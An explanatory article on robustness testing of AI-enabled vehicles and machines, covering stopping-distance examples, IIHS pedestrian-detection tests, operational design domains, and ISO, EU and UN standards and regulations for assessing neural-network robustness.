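# Robustness testing of AI-enabled physical systems: standards, methods and laboratory practice

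## What robustness means for a machine that senses and acts

Robustness testing of AI-enabled physical systems checks whether a machine that senses and acts through neural networks, such as a car, robot or drone, still performs well enough when its conditions change. The change may come from rain, glare, clutter, a worn part, an odd movement or an attacker. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights, which developers set by training on examples instead of writing rules. Nobody can tell from the weights alone how the network will respond to an image unlike its examples. Many established methods of validating software therefore do not carry over directly, as the International Organization for Standardization observed in its overview of the field, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (ISO, 2021).

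### From the camera to the brakes

A car is driving down a city street at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A camera records the scene. Perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, marks a region of the image as a pedestrian and estimates how far away the person is. Control, the part that decides and carries out movement, calculates whether the two paths will cross and, if so, signals the brakes. Pressure builds in the brake lines, and the tyres slow the car as much as the road surface allows.

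At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 m each second. If perception reports the pedestrian 0.3 s late, the car travels about 4.2 m further before the rest of the chain can even start. The whole stopping distance is

*d = v·t + v²/(2a)*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay between the pedestrian becoming visible and the brakes taking hold, and *a* the deceleration. With a deceleration of 8 m/s², a hard stop on dry asphalt, the braking term alone comes to about 12 m. Suppose that the car would have stopped just short of the pedestrian. With the extra 0.3 s it reaches the same spot at √(2 × 8 × 4.2) ≈ 8.2 m/s, or about 29 km/h.

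Rain makes this worse by blurring the image and reducing the tyres' grip. If deceleration falls to 5 m/s², the braking term grows to 19.3 m, so the car needs about 7 m more warning just when the blurred image makes early detection harder. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, criticised the usual perception scores for leaving this out. To compute such a score, developers compare the boxes that a network draws around objects with boxes drawn by people. They count a detection as correct if the overlap of the two boxes, divided by the total area they cover together, exceeds a cut-off (0.5 in the Pascal VOC image benchmark, 0.7 in the driving benchmark KITTI). The common scores based on this count treat each frame separately, and they do not measure how late the network first found an object or whether the object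 was in the car's path.

Two networks can detect a pedestrian in the same share of frames but differ in how soon the car can respond. Suppose a camera that takes ten frames a second records a pedestrian for three seconds, or 30 frames. One network misses the first three frames and detects the pedestrian in all the others. Another misses three frames scattered through the second half, and the tracking software bridges the gaps. Both networks detect the pedestrian in 90% of the frames, but the first does so 0.3 seconds late, and a car moving at 14 m/s travels 4.2 m in that time.

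Perception performance can also be a poor guide to behaviour in other ways. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work in which small perception errors led to disproportionately large control failures. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) presents a mathematical model of accidents at junctions. Perception failures were rare under the values chosen for the model, so the failure rate of the driving policy (the rules by which the car chooses its actions) dominated the outcome. A better perception score would therefore have done little for safety in that model.

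Testing each component separately cannot establish whether the whole system will operate safely, as *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) pointed out. That requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. For example, when a car brakes for a pedestrian, its nose dips and the pedestrian shifts in the camera image. If the perception network then fails to detect the pedestrian, the controller may release the brakes. An open-loop test cannot reveal this kind of failure because it plays a fixed recording regardless of what the system decides.

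Open-loop scores can still be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving* (2026) compared eight driving methods on an open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, and a closed-loop one, Bench2Drive. The traditional score, which measures how far a planned path strays from the recorded one, had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving quality (−0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1). A composite score that includes collisions, staying on the drivable area and progress along the route had a correlation of 0.90. The sample was small, however, and even the composite score ranked some methods in the wrong order. It can help a developer choose which version to test next, but it is weak evidence of how a particular car will behave.

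### Which performance, and against which changes

In practice, robustness is a system's ability to keep its level of performance when conditions change. A test result has a clear meaning only if it specifies both the performance and the conditions, which *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". ISO's 2021 report has a stricter definition, which requires an AI system to keep its level of performance "under any circumstances". No machine meets that definition, and no laboratory could test for it.

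For the braking car, performance might be the share of its speed that it loses before reaching the pedestrian. But a car that brakes hard at every shadow would also score well on that measure, so a careful tester also counts false alarms. A change in input or surroundings that a tester deliberately applies or seeks out, such as fog, image noise or a shifted camera, is usually called a perturbation.

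The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, answered both questions clearly in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). On a test track, its researchers drove three 2023-model vehicles at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed their path in the dark. They varied only the dummy's clothing, the crosswalk lighting and, in some runs, the headlight beam. They measured performance as the average reduction in speed. The table shows some of the low-beam results for black clothing, with and without reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

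| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black clothing | With reflective strips | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 39 points |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 84 points |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

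The last column shows the performance drop, which is the score in normal conditions minus the score under a perturbation. Here, black clothing serves as the normal condition. To decide whether a system passes, the tester needs a threshold for the drop. ISO's draft on statistical methods, ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), would require testers to set this threshold before the test. This guards against a tester seeing a drop of 39 points and then justifying a threshold of 40. The right threshold depends on the use, and Tamponi and colleagues argue for less tolerance where the risk is higher.

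On an unlit road, the Honda and the Subaru both have a drop of zero, because the Subaru stopped every time and the Honda did not slow at all, whatever the dummy wore. Measured by the drop alone, the two cars are equally robust, so the drop is only meaningful if the starting level was acceptable. Robustness and ordinary accuracy therefore need separate figures. Accuracy (or whatever score fits the task) describes how well the system performs in typical conditions, and robustness describes how well it maintains that performance when conditions become unfavourable.

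Perturbations do not always act in the expected direction. With the dummy in white, the Honda reduced its speed by 0% without lighting, 95% at 10 lux and 62% at 20 lux. Testing only the darkest and brightest settings would have missed the best result. The researchers could not explain why the Honda and the Mazda failed when the dummy wore reflective strips, and three cars are weak evidence about the whole market. Still, newer vehicles show a similar spread. AAA (2025), the American motoring federation, ran closed-course tests on cars from model years 2024 and 2025. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, the effects of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. In the same tests, cars avoided the pedestrian target at night 60% of the time, compared with 0% in 2019.

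### Inside and outside the intended conditions

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which it is meant to work. For the braking car, it might cover urban roads up to 60 km/h, by day and night, in rain up to a given intensity, but not in snow. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts such conditions into scenery (road types, junctions, surfaces), the environment (weather, light, connectivity) and the things that move. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, a draft UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to describe the ODD, including its geographic and speed limits.

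An ODD specifies the conditions a car is designed to operate in, but real conditions can fall outside it. ISO therefore distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions of the place where the car will run. If snow falls there and the ODD excludes snow, the car needs a fallback, such as coming to a safe stop. An ODD also differs from a scenario, which is a described sequence of events whose parameters a tester can vary. For example, "rain up to 10 mm per hour" belongs to an ODD, while "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at 1.5 m/s when the car is 25 m away" is a scenario.

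Once the domain is defined, a tester can assess robustness both inside and outside it. ISO illustrates the difference with a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended use, such as a poor microphone or background speech. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness concerns data from outside the domain, such as Austrian German, or familiar data in unfamiliar proportions. For the braking car, a pedestrian under an umbrella in permitted rain is an in-domain case, and a pedestrian in a snowstorm is an OOD case. It is also an OOD case if a fleet drives mostly at night but developers trained and tested its network mostly on daytime traffic, even if each image is ordinary.

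The criterion for success can change at the edge of a system's domain. If snow is outside a car's domain, the tester may check whether the car recognises that it has left the domain and hands over control or stops, rather than how well it brakes. ISO also accepts this as a form of robustness, and the test then measures how reliably the system detects the condition.

Perturbations also differ in their cause. Natural ones, such as fog or a low sun, arise by themselves. Deliberate ones are meant to make the system fail, such as a barely noticeable pattern added to an image so that the network misreads it. Resistance to deliberate perturbations is called adversarial robustness. Tamponi and colleagues treat natural robustness as another name for robustness to OOD data, whereas ISO's draft classifies adversarial robustness as a kind of in-domain robustness. It is clearer to separate a perturbation's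 cause from whether it lies inside the ODD, because both fog and attacks can occur inside or outside it. The cause matters for choosing a test. A tester can estimate how often natural conditions occur and sample from them, but an attacker looks for the worst case, however rare it would be by chance. The reflective strips are natural perturbations, though they affected two of the cars as badly as a successful attack would have.

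### Working as built, and still unsafe

Road vehicle engineers have long used functional safety to deal with hazards from malfunctions in electronic systems, such as a broken cable, a failed memory chip or a software bug. The ISO 26262 series covers these hazards, on the assumption that the function itself would be safe if everything worked as intended.

A camera can work exactly as built and still deliver an image in which the network misses a pedestrian. ISO (2022) addressed such failures in ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards with several causes, including a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input or to diverse environmental conditions. In ISO's own example, an emergency braking system with no defective parts mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on an open highway. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is called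 the triggering condition, and robustness testing is largely a search for such conditions. For neural networks in cars, ISO (2024) kept malfunctions and insufficiencies separate in ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. A separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks.

This distinction is a convention of the car industry, and other fields need not make it in the same way. ISO's general definition of robustness is deliberately broad enough to include hardware failure. A test plan should state how it classifies borderline cases, such as a lens that has slowly gone cloudy.

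### Who tests, and by which documents

The developer does most of the testing because only the developer has the network, its training data and the chance to repeat a test after every change. ISO 21448 has separate clauses for checking the sensing, the planning algorithm, the actuation and the integrated system. The drawback is that the developer also wants to sell the product. An independent laboratory has less at stake in the result, but the developer is often its paying customer. The laboratory therefore relies on accreditation, which is formal recognition by an authorised body that it is competent to perform listed tests.

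Where the law requires vehicles to be approved before sale, as in Europe, an approval authority makes the decision and usually leaves the testing to a technical service, an organisation it has designated. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. Consumer programmes such as Euro NCAP and the IIHS ratings have no legal power, but manufacturers respond to the scores they publish. IIHS reports that carmakers are working on night-time braking because its ratings now emphasise it.

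The documents these testers follow differ in authority. An International Standard such as ISO 34503 contains requirements that a company can claim to meet, but its use is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. A technical report such as ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 gives background and sets no requirements. Technical specifications and publicly available specifications (such as ISO/PAS 8800) let a committee publish guidance before a field is settled enough for a full standard. Drafts may still change, and ISO forbids citing them as standards. Most of the finished texts are available only for purchase, and Tamponi and colleagues note that researchers often use their own definitions as a result.

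A test protocol fixes the speed, the dummy, the lighting, the number of runs and the scoring, so that two laboratories can carry out the same test. A good result applies to those conditions and may not hold far outside them. In the regular IIHS night test, the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda CR-V was rated "advanced", but the same model did not slow in any run with the dummy wearing reflective strips.

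In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, governs the approval of automated cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. Manufacturers must convince the safety authorities with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. The European Union's AI Act requires robustness in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards, which Tamponi and colleagues consider too general to provide it.

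## Standards and laws that call for robustness tests

The maker of the braking car will find many documents that call for evidence of robustness but very few that set a numerical requirement. Technical standards explain how to assess a neural network, organise its testing or argue that the finished machine is safe. Laws require the company to produce evidence, but mostly leave the choice of tests to the company, standards or an approval authority.

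### Standards a company can choose to follow

ISO writes most of the general AI standards together with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their series *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* covers the network itself. Voting on its third part had closed by June 2026, but the part was still a draft. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) covers the organisation of testing, and a companion draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers proofs, simulation and other analysis. The other documents in the table cover safety arguments for particular kinds of product.

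| Question | Document | Status | Robustness evidence | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How robust is this network? | ISO/IEC 24029, parts 1 to 3 | Report (2021), standard (2023), draft | Statistics, proofs, trials | Relevant perturbations, size of an acceptable drop |
| How should a team organise AI testing? | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Specification (November 2025) | Tests that follow from a risk analysis, with records | Which risks to list, when to pass |
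| What can analysis add to testing? | ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Draft, back with the committee since October 2025 | Proofs, simulation, evaluation | Choice among them |
| Is the AI in this car safe? | ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification (2024) | Evidence that the AI meets requirements derived from vehicle hazards | Metrics and target values |
| Can AI carry out a safety function? | ISO/IEC TR 5469, then TS 22440 | Report (2024), successor in draft in 2025 | Evidence on the network, or a safeguard outside it | How much evidence is enough |
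| Is this driverless product safe? | UL 4600 | Third edition (2023) | A safety case that covers perception and machine learning | Tests and pass marks |
| Can this network fly? | SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft | Records of each development step, performance across the ODD | Values, agreed with the authority |

TS 42119-2 requires users to follow the test processes and record-keeping rules of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the general series on software testing. In those processes, testers choose tests based on a risk analysis. For the braking car, a team might list the risk that the network misses pedestrians in heavy rain. The team would estimate how likely this is and how severe the consequences would be, then combine the two into a level of exposure. A high level would justify work at several stages. The team could check whether the training images include enough rain, run the trained network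 on rainy images, then drive the whole car in rain. Ordinary software testing has no counterpart to the checks on data and the trained model, so ISO/IEC added them as separate levels between testing individual code units and testing connected components.

The specification also calls for teams to repeat the model tests after release, because performance can fall as input data changes over time. Engineers call this concept drift. It could happen if a city replaced its street lamps with ones of a different colour.

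The weak point of this method is the list of risks, because a team that never thinks of reflective clothing will not plan a test for it. A team is also allowed to accept a risk, transfer it to someone else or prepare a contingency plan instead of testing. An auditor who finds all the records in order learns that the company chose its tests for stated reasons, but not how the car performs in rain.

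The draft of 42119-3 covers formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system), simulation, and evaluation methods such as benchmarks. ISO/IEC intended these to complement testing and did not prescribe one approach for all systems. Members voted on the text between July and September 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. The draft notes that developers have tested automated cars mainly among human drivers, and that as automated cars become more common, it will be harder to say in advance what the right result of a test is. It also warns that consistent behaviour is not always desirable. The braking car should brake earlier on a wet road than on a dry one. A test that counted every change in behaviour as a loss of robustness would penalise it for this, so it is better to measure whether the car avoids the pedestrian.

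### Standards for arguing that a machine is safe

To judge whether a drop in a network's score affects safety, engineers need to connect it to a hazard. They usually do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies this idea to AI in road vehicles. Developers start from a hazard at the level of the vehicle and derive requirements for the AI component and its training and test data. For the braking car, the hazard is hitting a pedestrian. The car needs 19.3 m to stop from 50 km/h on a wet road, and it travels another 6.9 m if braking starts half a second after the first detection. The network must therefore detect the pedestrian from at least 26.2 m away, even in the heaviest rain that the ODD permits. The robustness test can then measure the share of encounters in which detection comes in time. ISO/PAS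 8800 does not set a minimum for that share, so the developer has to justify one from the risk, for example from how often pedestrians cross in heavy rain and how fast the car would still be going when it reached them.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers any safety function that involves AI. It sorts cases by how the AI contributes to safety and how well existing safety engineering can deal with the technology. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify additional measures that compensate. For Class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of measures.

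The way a machine uses AI can matter more than the quality of its neural network. Suppose a factory robot plans its movements with a neural network, while a conventional light curtain cuts the power whenever a person reaches in. An error by the network may damage a workpiece, but the curtain still protects the person. If the factory replaces the curtain with a neural network that uses camera images to trigger the stop, the same kind of error can injure someone, and the manufacturer needs far stronger evidence of robustness. The report only gives guidance, but its successor, TS 22440, will add requirements, with guidance and worked examples in separate parts.

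UL 4600, from the American standards and testing organisation UL, covers products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. It sets out in detail which topics a safety case must address, including perception and machine learning, and requires an independent assessment of the case. It also requires indicators that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold once the product is in use. If the argument for the braking car assumes that the network detects 99% of pedestrians in time, a figure that UL 4600 does not set, the company needs a way to notice when the real figure falls to 97%.

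In aviation, SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are jointly drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for developing and approving products that contain machine learning. Following aviation tradition, it requires a record of each development step, from the requirements through the data to the trained model, so that an authority can trace every requirement to evidence. The draft concentrates on models that stop learning before they enter service, which is sensible for robustness because test results may be of little use once a model's weights change.

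### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, high-risk AI systems must be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an "appropriate" level, and must stay that way over their whole lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also requires measures against attacks, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Systems that continue to learn after sale need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data.

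Article 15 does not define "appropriate". Other articles narrow the provider's freedom somewhat. Article 9 requires testing before the system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds the provider set beforehand. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness the provider tested and any known circumstances that may affect it. A provider could still choose a lenient threshold, but would have to tell its customers what the system achieved.

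Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, aircraft or drones covered by EU vehicle and aviation laws, because Article 2 exempts them from most of the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes technical rules under those laws. For the braking car, the Act therefore mainly influences future vehicle rules, and the car still needs type approval to reach the market.

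For the products that Article 15 does cover, harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. These are European standards that give a presumption of conformity with the law they support once the Commission has cited them in the Official Journal. A provider may use another method but must show that it is sufficient. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the original deadline was 30 April 2025. In November 2025 they counted 25 ongoing activities and 15 published documents, with the requested standards due by early 2026. Robustness falls under a planned "AI trustworthiness framework", and separate specifications will deal with computer vision and language processing.

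ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which CEN and CENELEC have adopted, is a technical report without requirements, so a provider cannot conform to it or gain a presumption of conformity from it. Tamponi and colleagues overstate its status when they describe it as an existing harmonised standard. Until the Commission cites a standard on robustness, providers have to defend their own choice of perturbations, metrics and thresholds.

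Slow progress on standards was a main reason for postponing the law. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Many of the high-risk duties would have begun six days later. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates. High-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as critical infrastructure and employment, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems that fall under the product laws listed in Annex I, such as safety components in lifts, have until 2 August 2028.

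### Machines that learn to protect people

A camera network that stops a robot arm when it detects a co-worker's hand near the gripper is performing a safety function. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, contains specific rules for this. On 20 January 2027, it replaces an older directive.

For most machinery, manufacturers can assess conformity themselves. The regulation removes this option for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machines that contain such systems. Manufacturers of these products must involve an independent notified body, even if they have followed every available standard. The wording clearly fits a system that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it fits a network whose weights the manufacturer has frozen before sale. Most networks in physical products are of this second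 kind.

Under the regulation's safety requirements, control systems must also withstand the stresses of normal operation and outside influences, including foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must set the limits of a safety function in their risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may alter settings in a way that creates a hazard, even during a learning phase. For the robot arm, an assessor could reasonably ask for tests with gloved hands, partly hidden hands, poor lighting and dust on the lens. The regulation does not list such conditions or set a maximum rate of missed hands.

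Sources disagree on how the Machinery Regulation now relates to the AI Act. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the political agreement of May 2026 exempted AI in machinery from being regulated under both laws at once. The final regulation amends the Machinery Regulation, which is consistent with that report. However, CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* lists machinery among the products whose AI Act obligations begin in August 2028. A manufacturer should check the consolidated legal text before deciding which assessment to prepare for. Waiting until 2028 would be unwise in either case, because the Machinery Regulation has its own requirements, which apply earlier.

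### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts that share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 international agreement, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under one from 1998.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the 1958 agreement covers the EU, Japan, South Korea and other places that approve vehicles before sale. Countries that apply a regulation under it recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in Japan does not need a second approval in Germany. The UN Regulation and the GTR both apply to cars that perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain (ODD), including those that may ask a person to take over. Driver assistance, such as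 automatic emergency braking, falls under other rules.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. It will not apply in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet. UN News and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both expected the regulation to take effect in about a month.

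The EU has usually brought such regulations into its own approval system (European Commission, 2025). It also has its own rules for approving automated driving systems, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), last consolidated in March 2026. In *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the United Kingdom to align its technical requirements with the UN text but keep the separate authorisation and licensing system of its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, so approval will be only one step there.

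The GTR does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. The parties to the 1998 agreement include the United States, China and Canada. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, states that each party is expected to start a process for incorporating a GTR, and to notify the forum in writing if it decides it cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and the GTR has few requirements of that kind. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA has instead begun updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and verification methods, and will take comments until July 2027.

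China has moved faster. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, was published on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In session minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a Chinese delegate explained that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

### What the UN rules require from a manufacturer

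The first duty is to run a safety management system, the set of processes by which a company finds hazards, assigns responsibility for them, approves changes and learns from incidents. It must cover the whole life of the driving system, and internal and external auditors check it periodically. An audit does not measure robustness, but auditors can check whether the company has a rule for repeating robustness tests after a change. For example, the results of earlier rain tests may no longer apply after engineers retrain a network.

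The manufacturer must also submit a safety case. For the braking car, the manufacturer might claim that the car avoids pedestrians in rain of up to 10 mm per hour wherever a careful driver would. One part of the argument is that the network detects pedestrians from at least 26 m away, and tests with rainy images and on a wet track could support this. Another is that the tyres deliver 5 m/s² of deceleration on wet asphalt, and showing this requires brake tests. A third is that the car detects when the rain exceeds the limit and comes to a safe stop. If any part lacks support, the whole claim is unsupported. For instance, a perception test with only adult dummies would not support a claim about children.

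The authority reviews the argument and its evidence. In the draft GTR that Sidley examined, authorities could also request demonstrations, audits or further tests. Manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible. The text sets qualitative requirements, such as detecting relevant objects and not causing a collision, but no quantitative performance limits. Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

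Overall, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and no single approach is considered better than the others, so their assumptions can differ considerably. If one company assumes that a careful driver reacts in 0.75 s and another assumes 1.5 s, the slower driver travels 10.4 m further at 50 km/h before braking. The second company's system then faces a much easier test, so an authority needs to examine the assumed driver as closely as the test result.

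Once cars are on the road, manufacturers must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each car must carry a device that records safety-related data. Monitoring can reveal perturbations that nobody thought to test, but crashes are too rare to give early warning, so the European Commission has looked at measurable signs of danger that occur more often. In a study listed by GlobalAutoRegs, it used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of everyday driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. These records describe human drivers. Automated cars may fail in other ways and so could need other indicators.

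Regulators are still working out how to apply the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK submitted a paper in September 2026 pointing out that Regulation No. 185 has some requirements with no specific assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions that match no requirement. Two authorities could fill such gaps differently while recognising each other's approvals. Japan has raised the case of cars where a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Arguing separately about perception and control, as in the example above, would also be difficult because there may be no separate perception output to test. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage their data and models, partly to avoid AI test procedures for each product. A joint guidance document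 for the two UN texts went to the forum's session in November 2026.

### General standards and their critics

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards leave too much to the provider. In their view, the perturbations that matter depend on the use, the data and the type of model, and the appropriate tests, metrics and thresholds depend on those perturbations, so a standard written for every AI system cannot specify them. Two companies could follow the same standard, one with a demanding test and the other with an easy one, and both claim compliance. Tamponi and colleagues also point out that the ISO/IEC 24029 series treats all neural networks alike and leaves out other kinds of AI.

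They support this with two studies of networks that classify medical images. One was built to detect kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The other was built to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on images from the United States. Both teams measured accuracy the same way before and after the change, but their robustness tests had almost nothing else in common.

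The comparison shows that two teams chose different tests, but not that either team's selection was complete, so it proves less than the paper suggests. A kidney cancer network can also receive images from an unfamiliar hospital, and an attacker could alter an X-ray. A general standard would help in both cases if it required every provider to consider both kinds of change and justify leaving one out.

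The strongest legal argument comes from the Commission's own request to the standards bodies. As Tamponi and colleagues read it, the request allows for specifications for particular sectors and uses, and calls for standards that offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them. The Commission's Joint Research Centre instead favours a small number of general requirements that are clear enough to apply in practice, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one text can be both that general and that clear.

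There are good practical reasons for the Joint Research Centre's position. A few general standards are easier to write and keep up to date, and JTC 21 missed its deadline even without a full set for each sector. Many machines also fit no established sector. A pavement delivery robot is neither a car nor a factory machine, but its maker still needs a standard to work from. A shared vocabulary also matters, because an assessor should be able to assume that "robustness" means the same thing in two files. If tests are detailed, developers may train for the listed conditions and neglect the others.

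The UN rules cover a single sector and took years of specialist work, yet they set no limit on how much performance a car may lose in rain. Writing standards for each sector would therefore not by itself produce the thresholds that Tamponi and colleagues want. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and regulators have so far preferred to have manufacturers justify a level of risk and then review the justification.

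Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards as a common core and adding standards for each domain, with lists of relevant perturbations. Standards bodies would maintain a public repository of recommended methods, which could change faster than the standards themselves. Providers could suggest new methods and share experience. A laboratory that discovered the problem with the reflective strips, for example, could soon have added them to such a list. The main danger is that companies would propose tests their own products already pass, so the repository would need editors with no stake in the results. A general standard could require each provider to state and justify which performance it tested, against which perturbations and with what threshold. Providers could still choose easy tests, but assessors and customers could recognise them.

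## Choosing the test conditions and the number of runs

A test plan for the braking car must specify which conditions to test and how many times to run each. Even its short ODD (urban roads up to 60 km/h, day and night, rain up to 10 mm per hour, no snow) allows far more combinations than any laboratory could run. Engineers therefore choose a small set and arrange it in a test matrix, in which each row is one run and each column is one condition.

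### From the stated domain to a list of conditions

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) lists attributes to start from. Scenery includes the type of zone, junctions, special structures, temporary structures and the drivable area, which has its own entries for geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. For each attribute, the manufacturer states what the ODD includes, excludes or allows only under a condition. The limits have to be objective, such as rain "up to 10 mm per hour" rather than "light rain", so that a tester knows what to set up.

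The list also shows which conditions a test plan omits. If a matrix has no column for temporary structures, nobody has tested the car at roadworks. ISO requires this kind of comparison between the set of test scenarios and the ODD, but the standard does not include test procedures for the individual attributes.

An ODD contains no events, so the planner next adds behaviour, including things that other road users should not do. The planner then turns "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car" into a description with ranges, such as "a pedestrian crosses at 1 to 3 m/s from behind a parked vehicle while the car travels at 20 to 60 km/h". Engineers call this a logical scenario. Picking one value from each range gives a concrete scenario, which a track team can run.

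The planner decides which attributes get a column by looking for triggering conditions, the ISO 21448 term for circumstances in which a working system can go wrong. One way to find them is to trace the system from camera to tyres and ask what could disrupt each step. A low sun can saturate the image, wet asphalt can reflect headlights, a parked van can hide the pedestrian until late, and standing water can lengthen the stopping distance. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Finding the unknown hazardous scenarios takes exploration, such as long drives on public roads or an automated search for failures in simulation.

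For the braking car, the result might be ten factors with three levels each.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Car speed | 20, 40, 60 km/h |
| Rain | none, 5, 10 mm per hour |
| Road surface | dry, wet, standing water |
| Natural light | day, low sun, night |
| Street lighting | off, 10, 20 lux |
| Road layout | straight, bend, junction |
| Obstruction | none, parked car, parked van |
| Pedestrian | child, adult, wheelchair user |
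| Crossing speed | 1, 1.5, 3 m/s |
| Clothing | white, black, black with reflective strips |

The levels should include the edges of the ODD, because performance is often worst there, and at least one level between them, as the Honda's results at 10 lux showed.

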